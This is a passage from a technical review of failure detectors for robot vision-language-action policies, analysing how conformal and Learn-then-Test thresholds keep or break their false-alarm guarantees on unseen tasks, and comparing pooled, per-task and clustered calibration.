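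SAFE's curves were close to this line for OpenVLA on LIBERO and for SimplerEnv. They fell below it for π0 on LIBERO and for π0-FAST on both LIBERO and the Franka arm, so SAFE raised more false alarms in those settings than the user allowed. No rival method stayed close to the line in every setting either. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the rates as numbers.

SAFE ranked failures better for π0-FAST on LIBERO than for OpenVLA, but it was better calibrated for OpenVLA, meeting its false-alarm targets there and missing them for π0-FAST.

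All of these curves come from a single random split, so chance could account for some of the deviation. OpenVLA on LIBERO has roughly 75 successful calibration rollouts. If half of them are used to set the band's width, as in the method of Xu and colleagues, and the unseen tasks supply about 80 successes, the measured false-alarm rate at a 10% target has a standard deviation of about 6 points even when every rollout comes from the same distribution. A detector whose true false-alarm rate is several points too high could therefore still produce a curve close to the line, and chance alone could put a curve a few points below it. The agreement on SimplerEnv is weaker evidence still, because the team averaged its metrics over two robots, and false-alarm rates of 3% and 17% would average to 10%.

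The design also lacks a control. Attributing the extra false alarms to the new tasks requires knowing the false alarm rate on fresh successful rollouts from the seen tasks, under the same threshold. SAFE used all the seen-task rollouts for either training or calibration, so none were left to measure this rate.

The SAFE paper notes in the method's defence that it catches more failures than its rivals at the same $\alpha$, and that a missed failure can do far more harm than a false alarm. Comparing detectors at the same $\alpha$ is not quite fair when their false-alarm rates exceed their targets by different amounts. Under the same normal assumption as before, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 80% catches 46% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10% and 70% at 25%. A detector that exceeds its target will therefore seem more sensitive than one that keeps to it, even if their scores are equally good.

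### Weak points in the protocol

SAFE chose its detector's hyperparameters on the same calibration rollouts it later used to set the threshold. For each experimental setup, it tried combinations of learning rate, regularisation and ways of condensing the activations (36 for OpenVLA, 192 for SimplerEnv and 12 for the Franka arm) and kept the one with the highest ROC-AUC on those rollouts. The chosen combination will have separated those successes from failures partly by luck, so the threshold is probably a little too low. This is a milder form of the error of calibrating on training rollouts. The selection also inflates the seen-task ROC-AUC, which makes the drop on unseen tasks look larger than it is.

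This choice did not use the unseen rollouts directly. However, the paper lists one best combination of settings per benchmark, and the three to five splits hold out different tasks. If the same combination was used for every split, a task that was unseen in one run may have influenced the choice through another run where it was seen. Tuning on a separate set of seen-task rollouts would remove the bias in the threshold, and choosing the settings separately within each split would remove the leak.

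LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed rollouts run to the time limit. A score that only counts steps would therefore separate failures from successes perfectly. SAFE-MLP is particularly prone to this problem because its score accumulates over the rollout, even if the network has learned nothing.

The team corrected for this by comparing all scores for each task at the length of its shortest rollout. The correction is sound, but it changes what the test measures. If a robot drops its object after the time when the fastest success finished, the rollout counts as a failure even though the detector's score stops before the drop. The cutoff also requires rollouts of the unseen task, which are available in an experiment but which an operator wouldn't have in advance. The paper describes the correction only for its ROC-AUC table, so elapsed time may still have helped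 SAFE catch failures in the alarm results on LIBERO.

On SimplerEnv and the Franka arm, successful and failed rollouts of a task have the same length, so a detector cannot use length to tell them apart. It may instead learn to recognise finished tasks, because after a success the robot spends the remaining steps with the task already done. According to the *SAFE* project page, scores stop rising at that stage. A detector that only recognised finished tasks would rank rollouts very well at the end but give no useful warning. Alarm timing can test for this. The team had people mark when they would have stepped in, and in the LIBERO rollouts of π0 and π0-FAST, SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before that moment. In some LIBERO rollouts the annotators saw no failure until time ran out, so no detector could be expected to catch those early.

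Different time limits also cause problems for the threshold. The Franka tasks run for 200 to 500 steps, and only three of the thirteen go past step 400. Beyond that step, a time-varying threshold is calibrated on successes from at most three tasks. When three unseen tasks are drawn at random, at most one of these long tasks is left for calibration about 11% of the time.

**Results on one to three unseen tasks are weak evidence about unseen tasks in general.** Tasks differ a lot in how easy their failures are to spot, as the standard deviations in the table show. SAFE-MLP's 73.3% for π0 on LIBERO has a standard deviation of 11.9 points over three splits, so its standard error is about 7 points, well above the differences of a few points between the leading methods. On SimplerEnv, each split has one unseen task per robot, so its false-alarm rate measures how the threshold did on that task and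 is almost no evidence of how it would do on another. Dropping the Coke-can task is also a problem here, because false alarms are the main harm a detector does on a task that almost always succeeds.

Repeating the false-alarm test on more splits would take little effort or compute. The code repository for *SAFE* contains the script that draws the curves and links to the recorded Franka and WidowX rollouts. There are 286 ways to hold out three of the thirteen Franka tasks, and at under a minute of training each, all of them would take less than five hours on one GPU.

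SAFE also acknowledges that its detector uses only the policy's last layer and covers only manipulation. It leaves open whether the detector would transfer from simulation to a real robot or from one robot body to another. It also leaves open how scene changes within a task affect the detector, which Rajaprakash and colleagues later studied with contrast sets. Other groups have since re-tested SAFE on more held-out tasks.

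## False-alarm targets as tasks grow less familiar

SAFE's experiments held out only one to three tasks per run and left no fresh successes from the seen tasks for comparison. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* addresses both limitations. Its detector, VLA-TuG, monitors GR00T N1.7, a VLA policy from NVIDIA, on 218 simulated tasks from the LIBERO-X benchmark, with ten rollouts each. The policy fails in 1,258 of the 2,180 rollouts (58%).

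VLA-TuG resembles SAFE-LSTM, except mainly in its training labels. SAFE-LSTM labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, whereas VLA-TuG uses Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to mark when the mistake becomes apparent in a video of the rollout. The detector trains only on the steps up to that moment, since later steps mostly show what a rollout looks like once it has failed. On skills absent from the training data, its early-detection score (defined below) was 39 with these labels and 22 with SAFE's.

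### Three degrees of unfamiliarity

Each LIBERO-X task has a skill, such as pushing a button or stacking objects. It also has a signature, which combines the skill with the kind of object, a spatial relation, a landmark and the length of the task. The team held out tasks in three ways:

- **New task.** 43 individual tasks are unseen, but their skills and signatures can still occur in training.
- **New combination.** 56 tasks are unseen, including every task that shares their signatures. Each component is familiar, but the combination is new.
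- **New skill.** Each of the eight skills is unseen in turn, which removes between 9 and 59 tasks.

The team also ran GR00T on a Kinova arm with eight real tasks, holding out one task at a time. In every experiment, they used 65% of the rollouts on seen tasks for training, 15% for choosing which version of the network to keep, and 10% for calibration. The remaining 10% provided the fresh rollouts that SAFE lacked.

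The early-detection score is the share of failures the detector flags at or before the marked moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that flags rollouts at random at the first step scores 20.

| Held out | VLA-TuG, seen | VLA-TuG, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
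| New task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 59.3 | 42.3 |
| New combination | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 | 53.7 | 46.2 |
| New skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 56.8 | 23.5 |
| One of eight real tasks | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 | 40.1 | 20.2 |

Most of VLA-TuG's loss comes with the mildest change. It loses 28 points on new tasks, 20 on new combinations and 29 on new skills. The two SAFE detectors do worst on new skills, where SAFE-MLP is close to chance. All three detectors are near chance on the unseen real tasks.

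The paper reports that VLA-TuG's margin over SAFE-LSTM grows as tasks become less familiar, from −1% on new tasks to +14% on new combinations and +30% on new skills. However, SAFE-MLP did better than SAFE-LSTM on new tasks and new combinations, and VLA-TuG's margins over SAFE-MLP there are −5% and +2%. VLA-TuG's advantage is clear only on new skills, where the standard deviation across the eight skills is 7 points for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for SAFE-LSTM. On the real robot, VLA-TuG leads by less than a point and falls behind if the marked failure times are moved one second later.

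Some of the gap between seen and unseen tasks may come from the detector recognising tasks rather than mistakes. Suppose a policy succeeds at 90% of attempts at one task and 10% at another, and a detector gives every rollout of the second task the same higher score. Its ROC-AUC over both tasks is 90%, although it cannot tell a good rollout from a bad one within either. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, found a related problem on LIBERO-10, where the usual tests of uncertainty scores mainly reward recognising which tasks the training demonstrations cover well and do little to measure how well the scores rank situations within a task. On LIBERO-X, the robot acts on the wrong object in 37% of failures. This error may depend largely on the instruction and the scene, so a detector that has seen other rollouts of the same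 task could learn to expect it.

### How often the false-alarm target held

The team used VLA-TuG's scores to set thresholds at seven target false-alarm rates in 14 runs. Three runs tested new tasks, three tested new combinations, and the other eight covered one skill each. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes. The table gives the results for the constant, rank-based threshold on peak scores.

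| Target rate | Seen: runs that met it | Seen: average rate | Unseen: runs that met it | Unseen: average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 of 14 | 9.3% | 7 of 14 | 15.6% |
| 15% | 8 of 14 | 14.2% | 2 of 14 | 25.8% |
| 20% | 8 of 14 | 19.2% | 3 of 14 | 37.2% |
| 25% | 8 of 14 | 25.1% | 1 of 14 | 48.7% |
| 30% | 8 of 14 | 28.6% | 0 of 14 | 56.9% |
| 40% | 9 of 14 | 37.6% | 0 of 14 | 69.8% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 46.1% | 0 of 14 | 79.2% |

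On seen tasks, the false-alarm rate was at or below its target in 57 to 71% of runs, which is about what to expect from a guarantee that holds on average. With 70 calibration successes and a 15% target, the threshold is the 61st smallest peak. By the beta law, the realised rate is then at or below 15% for 62% of calibration sets. Measuring the rate on about 70 fresh successes adds noise and lowers the expected share to about 60%, close to the 57% (8 of 14 runs) at the low end of the range. The average rates on seen tasks are also close to their targets, as expected.

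Changing tasks therefore reduced the number of runs that met the target from 8 to 2 or 3 at the 15% and 20% targets, and to none at targets of 30% and above. The paper summarises this as at most 21% of runs meeting the target on unseen tasks. That is true of the constant threshold at targets of 15% and above, but it met the 10% target in half the runs. The time-varying threshold met the 10% target in 36% of runs and the 15% target in 29%, and it also never met the 40% and 50% targets.

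How far false alarms exceed the target matters more to an operator than how many runs miss it. False alarms were 1.7 to 2 times as frequent on unseen tasks as on seen ones. The detector also caught fewer failures in time. At the 15% target, the share it caught fell from 65% to 51%, so the scores of successes and failures moved closer together on the new tasks. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more failures.

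Successes on unseen tasks seem to score higher mainly in the middle of the range, with less change near the top. If peak scores followed normal distributions and all shifted up equally, the jump in the false-alarm rate from 46% to 79% at the loosest target would require a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations. That shift would also raise the rate at the strictest target from 9% to about 34%, but the measured rate was 16%. One possible reason is that VLA-TuG's score cannot exceed 1, which limits how far the highest peaks can move.

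The 14 runs cover only ten distinct sets of unseen tasks, because the three new-task runs share the same 43 tasks and the three new-combination runs share the same 56. The calibration results also pool all 14 runs, so they show that false alarms increase on unseen tasks, but not whether they increase more on a new skill than on a new task.

### Certifying false alarms and early misses with Learn-then-Test

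VLA-TuG's preferred calibration method is Learn-then-Test, which limits both false alarms and missed failures. The user chooses a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$, a minimum share $\beta$ of failures to catch in time, and an error probability $\delta$. The procedure either returns thresholds that all meet both targets with probability at least $1-\delta$, or abstains. VLA-TuG sets $\delta$ to 10%.

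Learn-then-Test needs failed calibration rollouts with a marked failure time, as well as successes. It then works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds in advance. The team used 181 values between 0 and 1.
2. For each threshold, count how many of the $n_s$ calibration successes would raise an alarm. If the count is $c$, compute $p_1 = P(\text{Bin}(n_s, \alpha) \le c)$, the chance of so few alarms if the true false-alarm rate were exactly $\alpha$.
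3. Count how many of the $n_f$ calibration failures would have no alarm by the marked time. If the count is $m$, compute $p_2 = P(\text{Bin}(n_f, 1-\beta) \le m)$, the chance of so few misses if the detector caught exactly a share $\beta$.
4. Take the larger of $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the threshold's p-value, because the threshold must pass on both counts.
5. Test the thresholds in a fixed order, from low to high. Accept each one whose p-value is small enough and stop at the first that fails.
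6. Use the accepted threshold that catches the most calibration failures in time. If there is none, abstain.

The fixed order in step 5 keeps the probability of accepting any bad threshold no larger than the error probability of a single test. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so it can accept a bad one only if the first bad one it reaches passes its test. Testing all 181 thresholds independently would give bad ones many chances to pass by luck.

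A test sequence that began at the lowest threshold would end immediately, because that threshold flags almost every success. The team therefore used 40 sequences with different starting points and divided the 10% error probability among them, so each test must meet a level of 0.0025.

This makes the procedure very cautious. With 70 calibration successes and $\alpha = 15\%$, a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would flag 10.5 successes on average. It would flag two or fewer with probability 0.10%, and three or fewer with probability 0.45%. Splitting the 10% error probability 40 ways sets the cutoff at 0.25%, so Learn-then-Test accepts a threshold only if at most two of the 70 peaks cross it. Nine peaks cross the conformal threshold. A single sequence at the full 10% level would have allowed six, so much of the caution comes from the split.

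The test for missed failures is also strict. With 100 calibration failures and $\beta = 15\%$, the threshold must catch at least 27 of them in time. At a false-alarm target of 10%, certifying even $\beta = 10\%$ requires catching 20 of the 100 failures without raising an alarm on any of the 70 successes. The team reports no certified threshold at that false-alarm target.

### Whether the certified thresholds withstand the shift

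For each false-alarm target, the team reports the highest early-detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the 14 runs. The false-alarm rates below are averages over the certified runs only.

| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Certified runs | False alarms, seen | False alarms, unseen | Certified runs that met the false-alarm target on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
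| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 9.8% | 6 of 7 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 15.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 12.4% | 22.7% | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 24.5% | 6 of 7 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 24.1% | 43.3% | 6 of 10 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 59.2% | 4 of 10 |

On seen tasks, every certified run met both targets. On unseen tasks, 40 to 86% of certified runs met the false-alarm target and 57 to 90% met the early-detection target. The paper concludes that its guarantees hold far more often under distribution shift than those of conformal methods. The percentages support this, but they don't show that the method resists the shift, because there are two other explanations.

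The first is the wide margin. False alarms with Learn-then-Test also became 1.5 to 1.9 times as frequent on unseen tasks, much as they did with the conformal threshold. They started so far below the target that they often stayed under it after nearly doubling. Comparing the two methods at similar false-alarm rates on seen tasks removes this head start:

| Method and target | False alarms, seen | False alarms, unseen | Failures caught in time, unseen |
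|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Conformal, 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Learn-then-Test, 30% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| Conformal, 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 50.7% |
| Learn-then-Test, 50% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 77.6% |
| Conformal, 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 77.3% |

Within each pair, the results on unseen tasks are almost the same, though the comparison is approximate because the Learn-then-Test averages leave out runs without a certified threshold. Both methods choose one constant threshold on the same scores, so a change in the scores affects them equally. An engineer could get most of the protection on unseen tasks by running conformal prediction at half the intended target. Neither method estimates how much margin a new task needs, and at the 40% and 50% targets the margin was too small on average.

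The second explanation is that the count leaves out runs without a certified threshold. Learn-then-Test abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. Of all 14 runs, between 4 and 6 (29 to 43%) produced a threshold that met the false-alarm target on unseen tasks. This is still better than the conformal threshold's 0 to 3 runs, but far below 86%. The abstention rate also depends partly on how the team chose the early-detection targets. It picked the highest target that half the runs could certify, which made some abstentions almost certain. A lower target would have produced fewer.

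Abstaining can still be useful because the operator learns before deployment that the detector cannot support the requested rates. The conformal procedure, by contrast, returns a finite threshold for any detector, however poor, given enough successful calibration rollouts. But the decision to abstain depends only on calibration rollouts from seen tasks, so it cannot show whether the threshold will fail on a particular new task.

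Some of the certified pairs are also weak guarantees. From the two targets and the failure rate in the calibration set, the team computes a lower limit on the chance that an alarm is justified. For the pair of 15% false alarms and 15% early detection, this limit is 58%, the same as the calibration failure rate. A detector that flagged a random 15% of rollouts at the first step would satisfy that pair. Measured performance on seen tasks was much better, with 39% of failures caught in time at 5% false alarms, but the certificate covers only the targets.

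### Other held-out tests from 2026

Most other papers on VLA failure detection evaluate detectors on new tasks mainly with ranking metrics, or with accuracy measures that don't separate false alarms from missed failures.

*FailureSpot* trains on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tests on the other seven, whereas SAFE trains on seven and tests on three. It first trains a detector on signs of trouble in the policy's action chunks, such as frozen arms and inconsistent plans, then refines it on a few rollouts in which people have marked when the failure began. Its MLP version reaches a ROC-AUC on unseen tasks of 81.8% for π0, 82.6% for π0-FAST and 50.3% for OpenVLA, where it is no better than guessing. SAFE-MLP, retrained on the same three tasks, reaches 67.7%, 69.5% and 54.5%, all lower than in SAFE's own experiments. The rollouts and tuning also differ, but training on fewer tasks probably makes a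 detector transfer less well.

*FailureSpot* varies the target false-alarm rate from 2% to 90% and plots balanced accuracy over individual steps, but it does not report the realised false-alarm rate. If a robot misses a grasp, recovers and succeeds, the steps before recovery count as failure, so an alarm there counts as correct. The same alarm is false under the conformal guarantee, which counts whole successful rollouts.

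*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects failures from the policy's actions, without using its activations. For each action chunk, the detector takes the size of the commanded motion and the disagreement with the previous chunk, along with the time elapsed and an encoding of the task instruction. Its ROC-AUC over the first quarter of each rollout, averaged across four combinations of policy and benchmark, is 76.0% on seen tasks and 73.8% on unseen ones. SAFE-MLP falls from 76.5% to 64.8%. This supports the idea that activations carry details of the scene that don't transfer, while jerky or oversized motions look alike across tasks.

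The instruction encoding can help or hurt a failure detector on a new task. Huang and colleagues tested detectors on opening doors and drawers and measured a ROC-AUC of 83.0% with the correct instruction, 78.2% with one from the same category, 70.6% with no instruction and 49.1% with one from an unrelated category. An instruction far from anything in training could therefore be worse than none.

ActProbe uses the rank-based threshold on peak scores, with a default target of 15%. It plots the realised true-negative rate against the target for seen and unseen tasks, but its headline comparisons use ranking and F1, a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are justified. ActProbe sets the threshold on the same validation successes it uses to decide when to stop training, which probably makes the threshold slightly too low.

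On two unseen picking tasks with a real humanoid robot, ActProbe was right in 6 of 12 rollouts on the first and 5 of 12 on the second, compared with 2 and 3 for SAFE-MLP. However, on any task, either always raising an alarm or never raising one is right in at least 6 of 12 rollouts, so ActProbe did no better than the better of these two rules on either task.

In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, "calibration" instead means that a predicted probability matches how often the event happens, so rollouts with a predicted 70% chance of success succeed 70% of the time. The paper measures this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), at successive points of the rollout. Using a technique from reinforcement learning, it trains the predictor to agree at each step with its own prediction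 one step later, instead of training every step on the final outcome. Over 21 random splits into seen and unseen tasks, this gave lower Brier scores on the unseen tasks than conventional training.

A better Brier score doesn't ensure that a false-alarm target will hold on unfamiliar tasks. Well-calibrated probabilities let an operator judge how often an alarm is justified, while the conformal target limits how many successes are interrupted. The probabilities can also drift on new tasks. If a predictor learns an 85% success rate on seen tasks and always outputs it, its Brier score is 0.13 on those tasks but 0.41 on a task where the policy succeeds 45% of the time. Huang and colleagues also retested the method on early ranking. On unseen tasks, it barely changed SAFE-LSTM's average, from 62.4% to 62.2%, and lowered SAFE-MLP's from 64.8% to 62.2%.

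Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a detector so that the highest score in each failed rollout exceeds the highest score in each successful one. This acts directly on the peaks of successes, which determine the false-alarm rate. They use the time-varying conformal threshold at targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, and average the results. Their main results don't list false-alarm rates, but they give both balanced accuracy $b$ and ordinary accuracy $w$, which weights successes and failures by how often they occur. If the policy's success rate is $s$, the two measures determine the false-alarm rate:

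$$f = 1 - \frac{w - 2b(1-s)}{2s - 1}.$$

For π0 on LIBERO-10, with a success rate of 84.2%, this gives the following estimates for an average target of 20%:

| Detector | Estimated false alarms, seen | Estimated false alarms, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 6% | 7% |
| SAFE-MLP | 6% | 10% |
| LogpZO | 14% | 32% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 51% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14% | 55% |

These figures are rough because the success rate on the unseen tasks may differ from the overall rate. But for any success rate between 75% and 92%, the estimates for the last two detectors there stay between 49% and 61%. All five detectors had the same kind of threshold and the same targets, so the difference comes from how their scores respond to new tasks.

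The estimates for Hide-and-Seek and SAFE-MLP look much better than VLA-TuG's results on LIBERO-X, but their test is probably easier. The policy succeeds 84% of the time on LIBERO-10, so it is familiar with these tasks even when the detector is not. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, π0.5 succeeds only 40% of the time, and Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy falls from 85.6% on seen tasks to 71.3% on unseen ones. In a set of real cube tasks, SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy falls from 99.2% to 79.7%. Neither drop shows how much of the loss comes from extra false alarms.

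## One threshold for all tasks or one for each

Most of the detectors in the last section used a pooled threshold, a single cutoff computed from the calibration successes of all seen tasks together. By the rank argument, this threshold limits the average false-alarm rate over those tasks, but the rate on any one task can be far higher or lower. A per-task threshold controls the rate on each task, but it needs successful rollouts of that task, which an unseen task doesn't have.

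### Two tasks under one threshold

Suppose a robot succeeds equally often at closing drawers and at unfolding cloths. The peaks of successful rollouts are normal with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for drawers and 1.5 for cloths. Failures on each task peak 3 higher than successes, with the same spread. With plenty of calibration rollouts and a 10% target, the pooled threshold $t$ solves

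$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-\Phi(t)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-\Phi(t-1.5)\right] = 0.10,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The solution is about 2.37.

| | Drawers | Cloths |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| False alarms | 0.9% | 19% |
| Failures caught | 74% | 98% |
| Per-task threshold | 1.28 | 2.78 |
| False alarms | 10% | 10% |
| Failures caught | 96% | 96% |

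The pooled threshold meets its false-alarm target on average, but it interrupts nearly one in five successful cloth rollouts. It also misses a quarter of the drawer failures, because the cloth rollouts keep the threshold high. At the same average false-alarm rate, per-task thresholds catch 96% of all failures, compared with 86% for the pooled threshold.

The robot now gets a third task, hanging up a mug, on which the peak scores of successful runs average 2.5. The pooled threshold gives a false alarm rate of 55%. There is no rule for which per-task threshold to use for the new task. The cloth threshold, the higher of the two, gives 39%, and the drawer threshold gives 89%.

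A pooled threshold is also less fair to tasks the policy often fails at, because they contribute fewer successes to the pool. If the robot attempts drawers and cloths equally often but succeeds at 90% of drawers and 30% of cloths, drawers make up three quarters of the successes. The pooled threshold therefore drops to 1.96, and the false-alarm rate on cloths rises to 32% while the overall rate stays at 10%.

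### A separate threshold for each task

Group-conditional conformal prediction applies the rank rule separately inside each group of calibration data. Statisticians also call it Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter's divided canvases. With tasks as the groups, an engineer sorts the $n_g$ successful peaks of task $g$, takes the $\lceil (n_g+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest, and uses it for that task only. If the old and new successes of the task are exchangeable, then

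$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{success on task } g) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every task } g \text{ with its own threshold.}$$

This guarantee also holds when the mix of tasks changes. When the robot moved from a drawer-heavy workplace to a laundry, its false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 32.5%. The rate would have stayed at 10% with a threshold for each task.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, measured how much error rates under a pooled threshold can vary between classes in image classification. Their method gives each picture a set of candidate labels, containing every label whose score is at or below a threshold. Leaving out the true label corresponds to a false alarm, since in both cases a score exceeds a threshold it should have stayed under. On 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 labels, a pooled threshold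 with a 10% target left out the true label 10.2% of the time overall, but 49.2% of the time for water jugs and 0.8% for flamingos.

*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) makes the same point about robots. A global threshold gives too little protection on tasks with high violation rates, so its method computes one per task from 375 calibration examples spread over ten tasks. The method uses these thresholds to let a VLA policy decline an action before executing it if its score is too high, rather than to raise alarms during a rollout. However, the per-task guarantee appears stronger than the threshold rule supports. The rule limits the share of all examples that are both executed and in violation, whereas the theorem limits the share of executed actions that are in violation. If the policy declines half its actions, a 5% limit on the first share allows 10% on the second.

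Per-task thresholds are noisy when each task has few successes. With ten successes and a 10% target, the threshold is the largest of the ten peak scores, and the realised false-alarm rate exceeds 20% with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%. An engineer who calibrates 50 tasks this way should expect about five of them to have false-alarm rates above 20%.

For an unseen task, $n_g$ is zero, so the rule returns an infinite threshold and the alarm never sounds. This meets the false-alarm target but detects no failures.

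### Sharing a threshold among similar tasks

Ding and colleagues propose clustered conformal prediction as a compromise for groups with little data. In terms of tasks, it works as follows:

1. Split the calibration successes at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each task by a short list of quantiles of its peaks, such as the 50th, 60th, 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles.
3. Cluster the tasks by these lists, so that tasks with similar distributions of peaks end up together. Tasks with too few successes go into a "null" cluster.
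4. In the second part, apply the rank rule once for each cluster, using the peaks of all its tasks. Tasks in the null cluster get the pooled threshold.

The method limits the average false-alarm rate within each cluster to $\alpha$. If the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between any two tasks in a cluster is at most $\epsilon$, the rate on each task is at most $\alpha + \epsilon$. In the example, $\alpha$ is 10% and drawers and cloths are 55 percentage points apart, so putting them in one cluster would give a useless bound of 65%. Two tasks whose means differ by 0.2 are 8 points apart, which gives a bound of 18%, but their actual rates under a shared 10% threshold would be about 8% and 12%.

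The ImageNet experiments show when each option works best. The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between a label's coverage and the 90% target for two of the scores Ding and colleagues used. The softmax score is one minus the classifier's probability for the label, and the APS score is designed to make coverage more even across pictures.

| Examples per label | Softmax: pooled | Softmax: per label | Softmax: clustered | APS: pooled | APS: per label | APS: clustered |
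|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

With softmax scores, separate thresholds start to beat the pooled one somewhere between 20 and 50 examples per label. With APS scores, the pooled threshold is still slightly better at 75. Pooling therefore does little harm when scores are distributed similarly across groups.

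This suggests adjusting the score before splitting the data. In the earlier example of a cumulative score, successful drawer rollouts ended at 4 after 40 plans and successful cloth rollouts at 10 after 100. Dividing each score by the number of plans the task's time limit allows gives 0.1 for both, so one threshold works for the two tasks. For a new task, this correction needs only the time limit and no rollouts, but it cannot remove differences unrelated to length.

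Clustering needs more data than most robot experiments have. By default, Ding and colleagues use a fraction $K/(75+K)$ of the data to form clusters, where $K$ is roughly the number of groups with enough examples. At a 10% target, a group needs at least nine examples in that fraction to avoid the null cluster. With 7 tasks the fraction is 8.5%, so each task needs about 106 successes. With 13 tasks each needs about 61, and with 175 tasks only 13. On a benchmark the size of LIBERO-10, the default settings would therefore return the pooled threshold for every task. With 175 tasks and 20 successes each, they would form seven clusters and leave an average of 150 peaks per cluster for the final calibration.

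A new task cannot join a score-based cluster until it has scores. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compares such clusters with groups from a known hierarchy of classes. It describes the clusters as optimal for conformal prediction and the hierarchy as more informative about the underlying process. For robots, a hierarchy also lets an engineer place a task from its instruction alone, so a new drawer task could use the threshold of the other drawer tasks on its first attempt.

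That threshold comes with a guarantee only if successful runs of the new task get scores similar to those of successful runs in its group, and a shared skill may not ensure this. VLA-TuG's early-detection score fell by 28 points on held-out tasks, even though the skills in those tasks could occur in its training data.

### Treating each task as one data point

Any limit on false alarms for an unseen task depends on an assumption about that task. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) consider data that come in groups, such as several measurements on each of many patients, and assume that all the groups, including the next one, are random draws from one population.

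Pooling calibration rollouts across tasks is a problem when the detector is used on a new task. Thirty drawer rollouts all share the peculiarities of the drawer task, which a rollout of a new task doesn't have. A calibration set of 300 rollouts from ten tasks therefore contains only ten examples of what a task can be like.

The simplest repair is to pick one successful rollout at random from each of the $K$ calibration tasks and apply the rank rule to those $K$ peaks. Each peak is the result of drawing a task and then a successful rollout of it. A success on a new task comes about in the same way, so the $K+1$ peaks are exchangeable and the new one triggers an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. The threshold is finite only if $K \ge 1/\alpha - 1$, which means that

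$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

With 7 tasks the lowest possible target is 12.5%. With 13 it is 7.1%, and with 175 it is 0.6%. Recording more rollouts of the same tasks doesn't lower it. (The paper's own condition is $K \ge 2/\alpha - 1$, because it builds intervals with an upper and a lower end, and an alarm needs only the upper one.)

This method discards most of the rollouts, and its threshold depends on which ones the engineer happens to pick. Dunn and colleagues therefore repeat the draw many times and average the resulting p-values. For an alarm, the average over very many draws has a simple form. Let $S(u)$ be the share of a task's peaks at or above $u$, averaged over the tasks with equal weight. A rollout triggers an alarm when its peak $u$ satisfies

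$$\frac{1 + K\,S(u)}{K+1} \le \alpha.$$

This is almost the pooled threshold, with each task counting equally and a correction for having only $K$ tasks. With 175 tasks and a 10% target, the threshold is set so that 9.5% of the weighted peaks reach it. With 7 tasks and a 20% target, 8.6% do. The proof only guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most $2\alpha$, but Dunn and colleagues find that the rate is close to $\alpha$ in practice.

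A pooled threshold can thus be approximately right for new tasks if there are many calibration tasks and the new ones come from the same population, but the guarantee holds only on average over new tasks. Suppose the mean peak score of successful rollouts varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 1, and peaks within a task vary by the same amount. A threshold of 1.81 then gives exactly 10% false alarms on average, but 30% of new tasks have a rate above 10% and one in ten has a rate above 30%. An operator who runs the robot on a single new task for a year could therefore have a false-alarm rate well above 10% for the whole year.

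An operator who wants most new tasks to meet the target can use the highest of the per-task thresholds. If the tasks come from one population and each has plenty of rollouts, the new task needs a higher threshold than all $K$ old ones with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is one in three with two old tasks and one in eight with seven. The mug task in the example needed a higher threshold than any old task. Using the highest threshold misses more failures on the easy tasks. For example, the cloth threshold of 2.78 catches 59% of drawer failures instead of 96%.

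Dunn and colleagues also analyse a finite-sample version of this idea, which sets limits within each group and then ranks those limits across groups. At a 10% target, it needs at least 39 groups with 39 observations each, and it was still more cautious than necessary.

### Calibration tasks that the detector has not trained on

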